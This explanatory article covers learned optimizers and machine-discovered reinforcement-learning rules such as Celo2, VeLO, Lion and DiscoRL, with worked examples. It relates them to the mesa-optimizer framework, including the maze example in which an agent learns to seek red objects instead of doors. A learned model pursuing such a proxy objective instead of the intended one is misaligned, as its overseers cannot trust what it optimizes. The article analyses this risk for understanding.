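# Learned optimizers and the line between a training process and the agent it trains

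## What is a base optimizer, and what does it mean to learn one?

A learned optimizer is a procedure for training machine-learning systems that is itself a product of training. Most systems in use are trained by procedures that people designed. Someone picks a formula for adjusting the system, and the formula stays fixed while the system changes. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of learning the procedure instead to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed neural networks that take their own weights as input and predict how those weights should change, with an evolutionary algorithm to find networks that do this well. The wider field is called meta-learning, or learning to learn.

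Writers on AI safety usually describe training as a mechanical procedure with no aims of its own, and ask whether the system it produces might have aims. A learned optimizer is a training procedure that was itself produced by training, so it is less obvious whether to treat it as the procedure or as the system.

### Parameters, loss and update rules

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. When the input is a photograph, the photograph and the parameters together determine the output, such as "cat" or "dog". The loss is a number that measures how bad the outputs are on a set of examples, and training means changing the parameters until the loss is low.

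Large networks have billions of parameters, so trying out values blindly gets nowhere. Gradient descent uses slopes instead. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, each entry being the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little and the rest stayed put. Gradient descent moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new θ = θ − α × ∇L(θ)

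Here θ is the parameters, ∇L(θ) is the gradient of the loss at θ, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far to move. This formula is an update rule, a function that turns data, loss or reward into a change in a learner's parameters or state. People designed both this rule and Adam, a more elaborate one that is the usual choice for large models and uses running averages of past gradients to set the size of each parameter's step.

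Numbers such as α, which control how a model learns, are called hyperparameters. Somebody has to choose them, and a bad choice wastes a lot of computation. In an example from *Gradient Descent* (Chandra, Meijer and colleagues, 2019), plain gradient descent does badly at learning rates below 0.1, where the parameters change too slowly, and above 10, where the steps are too noisy for the parameters to settle. Finding the good range by hand means training the same model repeatedly.

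### The inner loop and the outer loop

An engineer who trains a model at five learning rates and keeps the best has run one search inside another. The inner loop trains the model with some update rule, and the outer loop changes that rule according to how the training went. In the textbook account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), the inner loop runs over the examples of one task and the outer loop runs over a set of tasks.

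The outer loop needs something to adjust and something to adjust it by. Call the adjustable numbers inside the update rule φ, the meta-parameters, and the score by which the outer loop compares update rules M, the meta-objective. The whole arrangement is then a problem on two levels:

choose φ to minimise M(θ*(φ)), where θ*(φ) are the parameters that the inner loop produces when it trains with φ

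M is usually an average over many tasks, and often over data that the inner loop never trained on. Hospedales and colleagues point out that the two levels are asymmetric, because the inner optimization depends on φ but cannot change φ while it runs.

Hospedales and colleagues acknowledge that, by a loose definition, the engineer with five learning rates is already doing meta-learning. They reserve the term for cases where the meta-objective is explicit and the outer loop optimizes the inner algorithm against it end to end, typically using gradients. In those cases, φ can be one learning rate, the starting values of the parameters, or even the loss function that the inner loop minimizes. It can also be the weights of a small neural network that takes in gradients and outputs parameter changes, which is the general form of learned optimization that *L-SR1* (2025) describes.

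M can also be defined in more than one way. *L-SR1* sums the loss over all the inner steps. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) uses the average loss over the run and describes the loss at the end of the run as a less common choice. The average and final losses can rank update rules differently, because the average also includes the loss from earlier steps, so a quick start improves it.

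### A learning rate, learned by hand

The smallest case has one parameter and one inner step. If the loss is L = θ²/2, it is lowest at θ = 0 and its gradient is θ. Starting from θ = 2, where the loss is 2, one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 gives θ = 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.8, and the loss drops to 1.8²/2 = 1.62.

Now suppose we want to improve the learning rate α, using that loss of 1.62 as the meta-objective. The step lands at θ = 2 − 2α, so θ falls by 2 for each unit increase in α. At θ = 1.8, the loss rises at a rate of 1.8 per unit of θ. By the chain rule, the loss changes at a rate of 1.8 × (−2) = −3.6 per unit of α. This is the meta-gradient, the gradient of the meta-objective with respect to the meta-parameter α, taken through the inner update. It is negative, so a slightly larger learning rate would have produced a lower loss.

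The outer loop then updates α by gradient descent, just as the inner loop updated θ. With an outer step size of 0.1, the new rate is 0.1 − 0.1 × (−3.6) = 0.46. Starting again from θ = 2, an inner step with this rate gives θ = 2 − 0.46 × 2 = 1.08 and a loss of 0.583 instead of 1.62. Another outer step raises the rate to 0.676 and lowers the loss to 0.21. Further outer steps bring the rate closer to 1, at which a single inner step lands exactly on the minimum.

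*Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (Baydin, Martínez Rubio and colleagues, 2017) derives the general version, which it credits to a neglected 1998 paper. For plain gradient descent, the meta-gradient is minus the dot product of two successive gradients, here −(1.8 × 2). The learning rate goes up when the two gradients point the same way, because it was too small, and comes down when they point in opposite directions, because the step overshot. *Online Architecture Search for Compressed Sensing based on Hypergradient Descent* (2026) still uses this formula and calls the outer step size the "meta learning rate".

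The hand calculation puts θ back to its starting value after changing the rate, but Baydin and colleagues do not. They change the rate after every step, assuming that the best rate moves little from one step to the next. With their method, the second step in the example would start from 1.8 with a rate of 0.46 and reach 0.972. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (Maclaurin and Duvenaud, 2015) instead updates the hyperparameters only after an entire training run. The hand calculation is closer to this second method, with a training run of one step. An outer loop can therefore update after every inner step or much less often.

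The outer step size of 0.1 was also picked by hand, but a third loop could learn it. Chandra and colleagues build towers of optimizers in which each one adjusts the hyperparameters of the one below. They report that the taller the tower, the less the hand-set number at the top matters, though it never goes away entirely. In one of their experiments, gradient descent with a fixed rate of 0.01 reached 77.5% test accuracy, and accuracy rose to 88.4% when a second gradient descent tuned the rate during training. They then froze the learned rate, 0.145, and trained again from the start without an outer loop, which gave 88.8%. A learned rate enters the formula like any other number, so nothing in this last run would show that a machine had picked it.

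A learned rule that works well on one task can fail on another. The learning rate of 1 that suits L = θ²/2 is too large for the steeper loss L = 2θ², where a step from θ = 2 lands at −6 and raises the loss from 8 to 72. Hospedales and colleagues call the general problem meta-overfitting. Moudgil and colleagues say that this problem and the computation required by the outer loop are why learned optimizers have seen little practical use compared with Adam.

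### Base, mesa and meta

The vocabulary AI safety researchers use for learned optimizers comes largely from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper begins by separating a system's purpose, the job that design or training has shaped it for, from its goal, a result that the system itself optimizes for. Every trained system has a purpose, but many have no goal. The paper's example is a bottle cap. A designer searched through possible shapes for one that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself runs no search. The paper says the same is generally true of an image classifier, which training has optimized for low error but which doesn't optimize anything itself.

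"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans, policies or similar for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, not just on whether its behaviour happens to maximise something. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so. Learning algorithms are optimizers because they search through possible parameters, and planning programs are optimizers because they search through possible plans.

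When training produces a network that itself runs a planning search, there are two optimizers. The learning algorithm is the base optimizer, and the criterion it uses to select among networks is the base objective. The network is the mesa-optimizer ("mesa" was proposed as an opposite of the Greek "meta", to mean "below" rather than "above"), and the criterion its own search uses is the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good scores in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. A search for doors and a search for red things earn the same reward there. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the first search would lead the agent to the doors and the second to the red objects.

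"Risks from Learned Optimization" mostly treats the base optimizer as a plain algorithm rather than a clever agent that decides to build a subagent, though it says some of its points would hold in that case too. This remark is meant to prevent a misreading of "mesa-optimizer", and the paper doesn't argue for it. In 2019 it hardly needed an argument, since the base optimizer in nearly every machine-learning project was some version of gradient descent, which updates the parameters θ to θ − α × ∇L(θ).

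Hubinger and colleagues knew that the formula could be learned, but they called this case meta-optimization and set it aside. Their glossary defines a meta-optimizer as a system tasked with producing a base optimizer, and their example is a meta-learning system that tunes gradient descent. Other machine-learning writers use the word in much the same way. In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) use it for the algorithm that updates the meta-level knowledge from the losses of the adapted models. Hubinger and colleagues write that a meta-optimizer finds a kind of learned optimizer, but not the kind that concerns them. Designers who use meta-optimization ask for an optimizer, because optimization is the task. Mesa-optimization occurs when the task is something else, such as getting through a maze, and search arises inside the model because it helps with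 that task.

It makes sense that they drew the line there. They worried that optimization might appear where nobody intended it, and that it might aim at the wrong thing. Asking for an optimizer and getting one removes the first worry but does much less about the second, because a rule that the outer loop selected for low loss on its training tasks may not lower loss in general, as the steeper parabola showed with a single number.

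### Where a learned update rule fits

Put the three layers in a column, and the names depend on where one starts counting.

| | Counting from the learner | Counting from the outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| Outer loop | meta-optimizer | base optimizer |
| Update rule | base optimizer, or its working part | learned algorithm; a mesa-optimizer if it searches |
| Learner | learned algorithm | what the learned algorithm acts on |

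The 2019 definitions do not settle the choice between the columns. The glossary defines a mesa-optimizer as any learned algorithm that is itself an optimizer, which includes a learned update rule if it performs internal search. The body of the paper excludes a learned update rule because it classifies optimizers by their task. Hubinger and colleagues come close to this problem when they discuss a proposal by Eric Drexler in which AI services build further services in a long chain. They note that a service in the middle could be "an optimizer in two respects": a meta-optimizer for the service below it and a mesa-optimizer with respect to the service above.

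Writers don't always use "inner" and "outer" the same way. When a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt, van Duijn and colleagues treat the pretrained model as the inner loop and say the prompt guides the outer one. By the definitions above, pretraining would be the outer loop and learning from the prompt the inner one.

The rate of 0.46 is a minimal example of the problem. An outer loop selected it for the loss that remained after training with it, so it has a purpose in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, as a bottle cap does. It is also part of the procedure that updates θ, and that procedure is a base optimizer by anyone's account. Nobody would say that 0.46 has a goal. If the number is replaced with a neural network that reads gradients, keeps a memory of earlier steps and decides each change to θ, both descriptions still apply, but it is no longer obvious whether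 the network pursues an objective, and whose.

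## How does a neural network learn to be an optimizer, and what does it compute?

In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016), Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues replaced the update formula with an LSTM, a neural network that carries memory from one step to the next. The LSTM took in gradients and returned parameter changes. An outer loop trained it by following the meta-gradient back through the updates, as in the hand calculation for one learning rate and one step. The same small network updated every parameter of the learner, so it could also train learners of other sizes.

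The LSTM beat generic hand-designed rules on the tasks it was trained on. Andrychowicz and colleagues also found that it generalized well to new tasks "with similar structure", and much of the work since then has been about that restriction to similar tasks.

### One step of Celo2

Celo2, which Moudgil and colleagues published in February 2026, shows what a current learned optimizer looks like. For every parameter, it first assembles a list of numbers. The list includes the gradient, the parameter's present value and three running averages of past gradients, each of which follows the rule

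new m = β × m + (1 − β) × g

where g is the current gradient. With β at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, the averages reach back roughly 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. A running average of this kind is called momentum. The list also has a running average of the squared gradient, which tracks how large the gradients tend to be, and similar averages for the row and column of the weight matrix that the parameter sits in. People designed all of these features. Adam keeps one average of the gradient and one of its square.

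Celo2 rescales each of a parameter's features to a standard size within that parameter's layer and passes them to a small network with two hidden layers of eight units. The network outputs a single number, the proposed change to the parameter. The older design that Celo2 adapts has four units per layer and 197 meta-parameters in total. Moudgil and colleagues tested different widths by training a language model with 30 million parameters. Going from four units to eight lowered the loss considerably, from 4.128 to 3.812, but widths of 16 and 32 did no better than eight, with losses of 3.857 and 3.869.

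The next step, normalization, divides all the proposed changes in a layer by their root mean square. Suppose a layer has four weights, and the network returns 0.03, −0.01, 0.01 and −0.03. Their root mean square is about 0.022, so normalization gives 1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and −1.34. Outputs ten times as large would give the same four numbers. The network therefore determines the signs and relative sizes of the changes, while the user sets the overall size of the step through the learning rate. Without normalization, the loss in the same test was 3.961 instead of 3.812. Adding normalization only after meta-training (the outer loop's training of the rule) gave a loss of 3.992, so the network has to learn with it in place.

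For weight matrices, one more operation comes just before the division. A matrix of proposed changes is often strong in a few directions and weak in the rest. Five rounds of a procedure called Newton–Schulz iteration bring the directions to roughly equal strength. Moudgil and colleagues took this from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024 that applies it to momentum. The full update is then

new θ = θ − α × Δ − α × λ × θ

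where Δ is the normalized output and the last term, called weight decay, pulls every parameter a little towards zero. Biases and a few other kinds of parameter get ordinary Adam updates instead, although a simpler version, Celo2-base, uses the learned network for everything and also trains stably.

### How the outer loop trains the network

The outer loop has to find good weights φ for the small network. Backpropagating through thousands of inner steps gives noisy meta-gradients because errors build up. Moudgil and colleagues instead use a form of evolution strategies. They make small random changes to φ, train a learner with the changed rule, and check whether the loss got better or worse.

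The learning-rate example shows why this works. There the chain rule gave a meta-gradient of −3.6 at a rate of 0.1. Trying two nearby rates gives the same answer without any calculus. A rate of 0.11 leaves a loss of 1.5842 after one step, and a rate of 0.09 leaves 1.6562. The difference is −0.072, and dividing by the gap of 0.02 between the rates gives −3.6. With many meta-parameters, the method nudges all of them at once and averages the nudges, weighting each by the result:

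meta-gradient ≈ average of M(φ + ε) × ε / σ²

Here ε is a random nudge and σ is its typical size.

In the plain version, judging a nudge takes a complete training run. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) used this approach to train the optimizer of the same name. Celo2's outer loop instead changes φ after every 50 inner steps, and the learner then continues from its current state. This takes much less compute, but the learner's state at step 500 depends on all the nudges since the run began, so the loss at that point isn't a fair measure of the latest nudge alone. Persistent evolution strategies, the variant that Celo2 uses, corrects for this by keeping a running sum of the nudges and attributing each 50-step segment's loss to the whole sum, which makes the estimate right on average.

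The learners trained on small tasks, classifying images from four standard datasets, shrunk to 8×8 pixels, in runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. To add variety, the outer loop multiplied each learner's starting parameters by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000. This rescaling mattered more than any other choice that Moudgil and colleagues tested. Without it, the language model's loss was 4.417 instead of 3.812.

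### How far the learned rules carry

Metz and colleagues trained VeLO for about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips. This took about 4,000 TPU-months, which Moudgil and colleagues estimate at roughly ten times the compute used to train GPT-3. VeLO's training tasks covered most common kinds of network and even included training other learned optimizers. The optimizer has no settings for the user to tune, but it trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 fairly small test tasks, and more than four times as fast on about half.

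VeLO performed worse on tasks unlike those it was trained on. Metz and colleagues report that it lagged behind tuned optimizers on models above roughly 500 million parameters, and few of its training tasks used models even a twentieth that size. A run with an 8-billion-parameter language model was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer. Moudgil and colleagues describe the same limit as a failure to generalize beyond 600 million parameters. VeLO also did worse than Adam at training a simulated four-legged robot to walk. Its meta-training included no reinforcement learning. Machine-discovered rules for reinforcement learning are a separate line of work.

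Celo2's meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours. Moudgil and colleagues then used Celo2 to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the tasks in its meta-training. The run was stable, and they report a lower loss than with VeLO or a well-tuned AdamW (Adam with weight decay). In an image-classification run 25 times longer than any in its meta-training, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps.

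Those results are impressive for a network that learned on 8×8 images, but much of the optimizer is hand-designed. The user supplies the learning rate and its schedule, and the Newton–Schulz step comes from Muon. Moudgil and colleagues came close to isolating the learned part by training a 124-million-parameter language model with a version of Celo2 that differed from Muon only in using the network's output in place of momentum. Celo2 had the lower loss for most of the run, but it finished at 3.35588 and Muon at 3.35636, a gap too small to show that the network ended up any better than a running average.

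Huang, Thérien and colleagues argued in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (July 2026) that the usual way of meta-training wastes computation. Every run starts from a randomly initialized learner, so meta-training keeps repeating the early steps, which are easy, and seldom reaches the late ones, where learned optimizers tend to fail. Their method, ELO, saves the learner at the point of lowest loss and starts most later runs from a saved state. Each run still lasts at most 2,000 steps, but it can continue from an earlier one. Increasing the resume probability from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the latest step reached in meta-training from 5,153 to 91,221.

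Resuming this frequently made meta-training unstable at first, because the network was trained on the hard late steps before it had learned to handle the early ones. Huang and colleagues solved this by having the network imitate the updates of a hand-designed optimizer early in meta-training, then steadily reducing the weight on imitation to zero. Muon was the best optimizer to imitate for Celo2's architecture.

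Celo2 retrained in this way beat AdamW on every task they tried. It also beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon was best at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues say that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones, and they suspect that four tiny image tasks are too narrow a training set. The February result showed that a learned rule can stay stable on a model a million times larger than its training tasks, but staying ahead of the best hand-designed rule at that size is harder. The two papers share an author, Eugene Belilovsky, and much of their test setup, so they are not independent checks on each other.

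A learned optimizer also needs extra computation, because it runs a small network for every parameter at every step. Janson, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *PyLO*, found that a straightforward implementation issues 74 to 252 separate GPU operations for each weight matrix. They rewrote the code and raised the speed of training an image model with VeLO from about 50 images per second to 191.

### What the networks compute

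In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) found that their learned optimizers had mostly rediscovered textbook techniques. The researchers trained recurrent networks (networks with a memory, like the LSTM of 2016) as optimizers on four small problems, from linear regression to a digit classifier with 82,250 parameters. The networks received only the gradient as input, so they had to learn anything resembling momentum or a learning-rate schedule during meta-training.

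One way to study a learned optimizer is to hold its memory fixed and plot the change it makes to a parameter against the gradient. For plain gradient descent, this plot is a straight line whose slope is set by the learning rate. Gradient clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens the line at both ends. Momentum shifts the line up or down according to past gradients, and RMSProp, a forerunner of Adam, changes its slope. Researchers can then compare the learned optimizer's plot with these shapes.

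To see how the memory itself changes, Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for fixed points, which are states that the memory stays in as long as the gradient doesn't change. Near a fixed point, the network behaves almost like a linear system, and a linear system splits into components that don't affect one another. Each component j follows

new v_j = β_j × v_j + α_j × g + constant

This is the momentum formula plus a constant, where β_j sets how long past gradients keep affecting the updates. In one optimizer for linear regression, a single component dominated, and its β and α matched the best possible momentum settings for the task. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran that component alone, it behaved almost exactly like the full network. At that stage of its training, the network had learned little besides momentum, but with more training it began to outperform momentum.

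The other mechanisms showed up in the plots:

- **Gradient clipping.** The curves flatten at large gradients. The optimizer for a problem with a steep curved valley made heavy use of the flat part, while the one for linear regression hardly reached it.
- **Learning-rate schedules.** With the gradient held at zero, the memory still drifts towards a fixed point, and the slope of the plot changes along the way. On two of the four tasks, the slope rose and then fell, like the warm-up and decay that engineers program by hand. The drift itself doesn't move the learner's parameters.
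- **Learning-rate adaptation.** A run of large gradients pulls the memory towards states where the slope is shallower, so the steps shrink. RMSProp has a similar effect, but the networks achieve it in a different way, and this is the main novelty in the paper's title.

The evidence is strongest for momentum, because the isolated component reproduced the whole optimizer. The evidence for the other mechanisms is mainly that the shapes match. The optimizer for the digit classifier also used different learning rates for different layers, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation. They could not explain why that optimizer's curve bends back at large gradients, and they say they do not fully understand how the mechanisms fit together.

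Celo2's network has less to learn because it receives momentum and the average squared gradient as inputs and the user sets the schedule. It only has to learn how to combine the inputs.

### Why VeLO's loss drops at the end

VeLO leaves much more to the learned part. For each weight matrix or bias vector, an LSTM with 512 units generates the weights of a tiny network that updates the individual parameters. The LSTMs also exchange a shared signal. Their inputs include statistics of the parameters and gradients, the current training loss and the fraction of training completed. Because of that last input, the user has to specify the total number of steps before the run begins, which *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) lists as a caveat. Metz and colleagues included the loss because it could allow complex behaviour, such as detecting that training has started to diverge.

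| | VeLO | Celo2 |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the planned run length | yes | no |
| Receives the training loss | yes | no |
| Overall step size | learned | set by the user |
| Meta-objective | loss at the end of the run | average loss over the run |
| Meta-training | about 4,000 TPU-months on varied tasks | 4.5 GPU-hours on four image tasks |

Metz and colleagues write that the loss under VeLO may level off and, in extreme cases, rise for part of the run. When they trained the same networks for different lengths between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, the loss dropped sharply just before the end of each run. VeLO's step sizes rise quickly at the start and shrink later, although nobody programmed a schedule. Within a single learner, the step sizes for different weight matrices can differ by up to six orders of magnitude.

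VeLO often does badly when training continues past the stated number of steps. Metz and colleagues compared several ways of extending a finished run on 620 tasks. Simply letting VeLO continue was the worst option in 52% of them, and in the runs they examined closely, the loss tended to rise slowly. Restarting the optimizer with a fresh memory often made the loss jump. Neither situation occurred during meta-training, when VeLO always started with a randomly initialized learner and stopped at the stated number of steps.

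Moudgil and colleagues attribute the unusual course of VeLO's training to its meta-objective, and Metz and colleagues had given much the same explanation. If only the final loss counts, a high loss halfway through carries no penalty, and the outer loop will favour any rule that ends with a lower loss. An average-loss objective would penalize the high loss midway. The explanation is plausible, but Celo2's smoother behaviour is only weak evidence for it, since the table lists several other differences that could also matter. Moudgil and colleagues also say that Celo2's normalization makes the size of the learner's parameters change much as it does under AdamW. A late drop in loss also occurs with hand-designed optimizers whose learning rate decays towards a planned end. The loss curves alone cannot show whether VeLO's use of the deadline amounts to pursuing an objective.

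### Rules short enough to read

An outer loop can also search over programs, and the result may be a few lines of ordinary mathematics. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) started from empty programs, changed them at random and kept the ones that performed best. On data labelled by randomly initialized neural networks, the search found programs that train a neural network by gradient descent. In other experiments, the search started from an existing algorithm and added a decaying learning rate when the task required fast training.

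Lion is the best-known optimizer found this way. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) presents it as the product of a program search, and *Grams* (2024) writes out its update in three lines:

u = sign(β₁ × m + (1 − β₁) × g)

new θ = θ − α × u

new m = β₂ × m + (1 − β₂) × g

The first line mixes the momentum m with the current gradient g and keeps only the sign, so every parameter moves up or down by α. Suppose β₁ is 0.9 and m is 0.5. If the current gradient is −2, the mix is 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25, and the parameter goes down by α, even though the current gradient alone would have pushed it up. If the gradient is −6, the mix is −0.15, and the parameter goes up by α.

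Lion uses less memory than Adam because it stores one running average per parameter instead of two. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* reports that Lion cut the computation for training image-generating diffusion models by up to 2.3 times compared with Adam. On language models its results were similar or better, but in some settings the gains were small or not statistically significant. Google has used Lion in the model that predicts clicks on search ads.

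Like VeLO, Lion came from an outer loop that selected rules by how well they trained other models. But its three lines have no room for a hidden search or a stored objective, so it plainly isn't a mesa-optimizer by the 2019 definition. Reaching the same conclusion about VeLO would require investigating its LSTMs, and Metz and colleagues listed reverse-engineering the optimizer as an open question. So learning an update rule doesn't by itself make it unclear whether the rule is a mesa-optimizer.

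Being able to read a rule doesn't fully explain why it works. According to *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023), Lion's designers think that taking the sign adds noise, which helps the trained model generalize, but this explanation came after the search had found the rule. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate evolutionary search that also found sign-based updates, though its optimizer keeps some of Adam's adaptive terms. Its running averages also give less weight to older steps than Adam's usual ones do, which may suit the 500-step runs used in the search better than longer training.

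## How are reinforcement-learning rules discovered by machine?

Reinforcement learning, which VeLO's meta-training left out, differs from classifying images because nobody supplies the right answers. An agent, such as a program that plays a video game, observes the state of the game, takes an action and receives a number called the reward, for instance the points it has just scored. Its policy is the function that gives each possible action a probability. Training should change the agent's parameters θ so that it collects more reward over time:

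J(θ) = average of r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less.

A good move may only pay off hundreds of steps later, so many hand-designed rules also train the agent to predict how much reward is still to come. This prediction is called the value. DQN, a standard hand-designed rule, trains it towards

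target = reward + γ × predicted value of the next state

Suppose the agent predicts 5, receives a reward of 1 and then predicts 6 for the next state. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the update raises the first prediction toward 6.4. Using one prediction to build the target for another is called bootstrapping. People decided what a DQN agent should predict and how to compute the target, but an outer loop can search for both.

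### Learned Policy Gradient

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) investigated whether a machine could find alternatives to ideas as basic as the value function. In its method, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the agent outputs a policy and a vector of predictions, y, with no preset meaning. An LSTM with about 200,000 parameters processes a stretch of play backwards. At each step it receives the reward, the discount factor γ, an end-of-episode flag, the probability the agent gave its chosen action, and y for the current and next states. Its outputs replace the usual formulas for updating the policy and the predictions. Because its inputs include y for the next state, the LSTM can learn to bootstrap but is not required to.

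The outer loop trained LPG with meta-gradients on simple tasks such as grid-worlds, where an agent moves between squares. The resulting rule could train agents on Atari video games. DiscoRL, from some of the same researchers at Google DeepMind, uses the same basic idea but learns from much harder environments.

### How DiscoRL updates an agent

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published DiscoRL in *Nature*, in the article *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. A DiscoRL agent outputs its policy π and two kinds of prediction without a fixed meaning: y, which depends on the state, and z, which depends on the state and an action. A second neural network, the meta-network, reads a trajectory of these outputs along with the actions and rewards. For every step it returns a target for each output, written π̂, ŷ and ẑ. The agent then changes its parameters to bring its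 outputs closer to the targets:

L(θ) = average over steps of D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux

The last term covers some extra predictions whose meaning people did fix, including an ordinary value estimate. D measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(p̂, p) = sum over outcomes of p̂ × log(p̂ / p)

It is zero when the two match. The agent treats the targets as fixed numbers while it takes its step, as a DQN agent does.

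For example, an agent might have two actions and a policy that gives each a probability of 0.5. The meta-network returns a target of 0.8 for the first action and 0.2 for the second, so D is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.193. The policy computes its probabilities from one score per action, and the gradient of D with respect to each score is the current probability minus the target, which gives −0.3 and 0.3. A gradient step with a learning rate of 1 raises the first score by 0.3 and lowers the second by the same amount. The probability of the first action rises to 0.65, and D falls to 0.057.

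The reward affects this calculation only through the meta-network, which took it as input and returned 0.8. A different meta-network could have returned 0.2 for the same trajectory, and the agent would have moved in the other direction.

### How the outer loop trains the meta-network

The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first its targets are arbitrary. If φ stands for those weights, the meta-objective is

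M(φ) = average of J(θ) over environments and over agents trained with φ

and the outer loop tries to raise it. In the two-action example, suppose the first action earns a reward of 1 and the second earns nothing. The agent's expected reward is then its probability of choosing the first action, 0.65 after the step. With a target of 0.9 instead of 0.8, it would have been 0.69. The meta-gradient therefore favours changes to φ that raise this target. If the second action were the one that paid, the same calculation would favour lowering it.

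In DiscoRL the calculation runs back through 20 agent updates instead of one:

meta-gradient ≈ average of (effect of φ on θ) × (effect of θ on J)

The first factor comes from tracing how θ depends on φ through all 20 updates, and the second comes from the agent's play afterwards. The outer loop can't learn directly from harm that a target does only after those 20 updates, because this gradient doesn't include it. However, the agent continues from the damaged state, which may affect later gradients.

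Oh and colleagues train a large population of agents at once, each in its own environment and all with the same meta-network. An agent's lifetime lasts 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps, after which a new agent replaces it. When discovery ends, the outer loop stops and the meta-network's weights stay fixed. Anyone can then use the meta-network as a learning rule to train new agents from scratch.

### How well the discovered rules work

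The first large run used 57 Atari games and produced a rule called Disco57. New agents trained with it reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 across those games. This is the average of the middle half of the scores, where random play scores 0 and a human reference player scores 1. According to Oh and colleagues, no earlier hand-designed rule did as well on this benchmark. The best version of Disco57 appeared after about 600 million steps per game, three times the longest agent lifetime, or roughly 34 billion steps across all the games.

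That test used new agents, but on the same games used to discover the rule. Success on other games is stronger evidence that the rule generalizes. Disco57 also worked without further changes on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and on the dungeon game NetHack. It could train agents with many more parameters than the agents used to discover it.

How well a discovered rule performed depended heavily on the environments used to discover it. A rule discovered on grid-worlds did much worse on Atari than Disco57 did. For a second rule, Disco103, Oh and colleagues added ProcGen and a set of 3D tasks to the Atari games, making 103 environments, and performance on unseen benchmarks improved. Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPU cores.

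Few groups can repeat an experiment of that size, but Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, ran the same procedure on a small budget, using sixteen artificial games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. The resulting rule trained agents better than the untrained meta-network on all 26 games tested, but it scored below DQN on each of six human-designed tasks. In the moon-landing task, average scores were −185 with the untrained meta-network, 47 with the new rule and 188 with DQN. Gaspard made only one discovery run, of 225 million steps, and could not tell whether the shortfall came from too little meta-training or from games that were too alike.

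*GREMLIN* also tests Disco103 on the same six tasks, and Disco103 beat DQN on only two. The agents were small, received short lists of numbers instead of images, and trained for 4 million steps. Both the agents and the training budget were unlike those in the *Nature* experiments, so the result doesn't contradict the Atari scores, but it suggests that Disco103 isn't a better replacement for DQN in every setting.

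### What the predictions track

Nobody assigned a meaning to y and z, so Oh and colleagues had to investigate what the two had come to represent. They found that the predictions carry information about events moderately far in the future, such as large rewards and changes in the entropy of the agent's policy. Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions and low when it nearly always picks the same one. A prediction of future entropy is therefore partly about the agent itself, because it indicates how settled the agent's behaviour will be.

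That analysis shows what information the predictions contain, but it doesn't define them. A formula specifies exactly which number a value function's prediction should equal, and nobody has an equivalent formula for y or z. Finding that y goes up before large rewards doesn't establish what target the meta-network would return for y in a new situation.

DiscoRL's source code also leaves the policy's target undefined: it contains an instruction to move the policy towards π̂, but no description of what π̂ should be. The code for the outer loop specifies the meta-objective, total reward, but that loop doesn't run when the frozen rule trains a new agent. The meta-network still receives the environment's reward, but as one input among several. **The quantity that the agent is trained towards is therefore specified only in the meta-network's weights.** The value estimate is an exception because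 it has a conventional target, but the policy still follows π̂.

In *GREMLIN*, when Gaspard trained agents with the meta-network's initial random weights, their average scores on the artificial games were within 0.01 of random play, on a scale where DQN scored 1. Agents trained with the weights found by discovery closed 88 to 98% of the gap to DQN on the games used for training. Both sets of agents had access to the reward. Someone could read a DQN agent's target in one line of code, but here the code was the same in both cases and only the meta-network's weights differed. It is also hard to say whether "base objective", in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, should refer to the reward, the loss L or whatever the weights encode.

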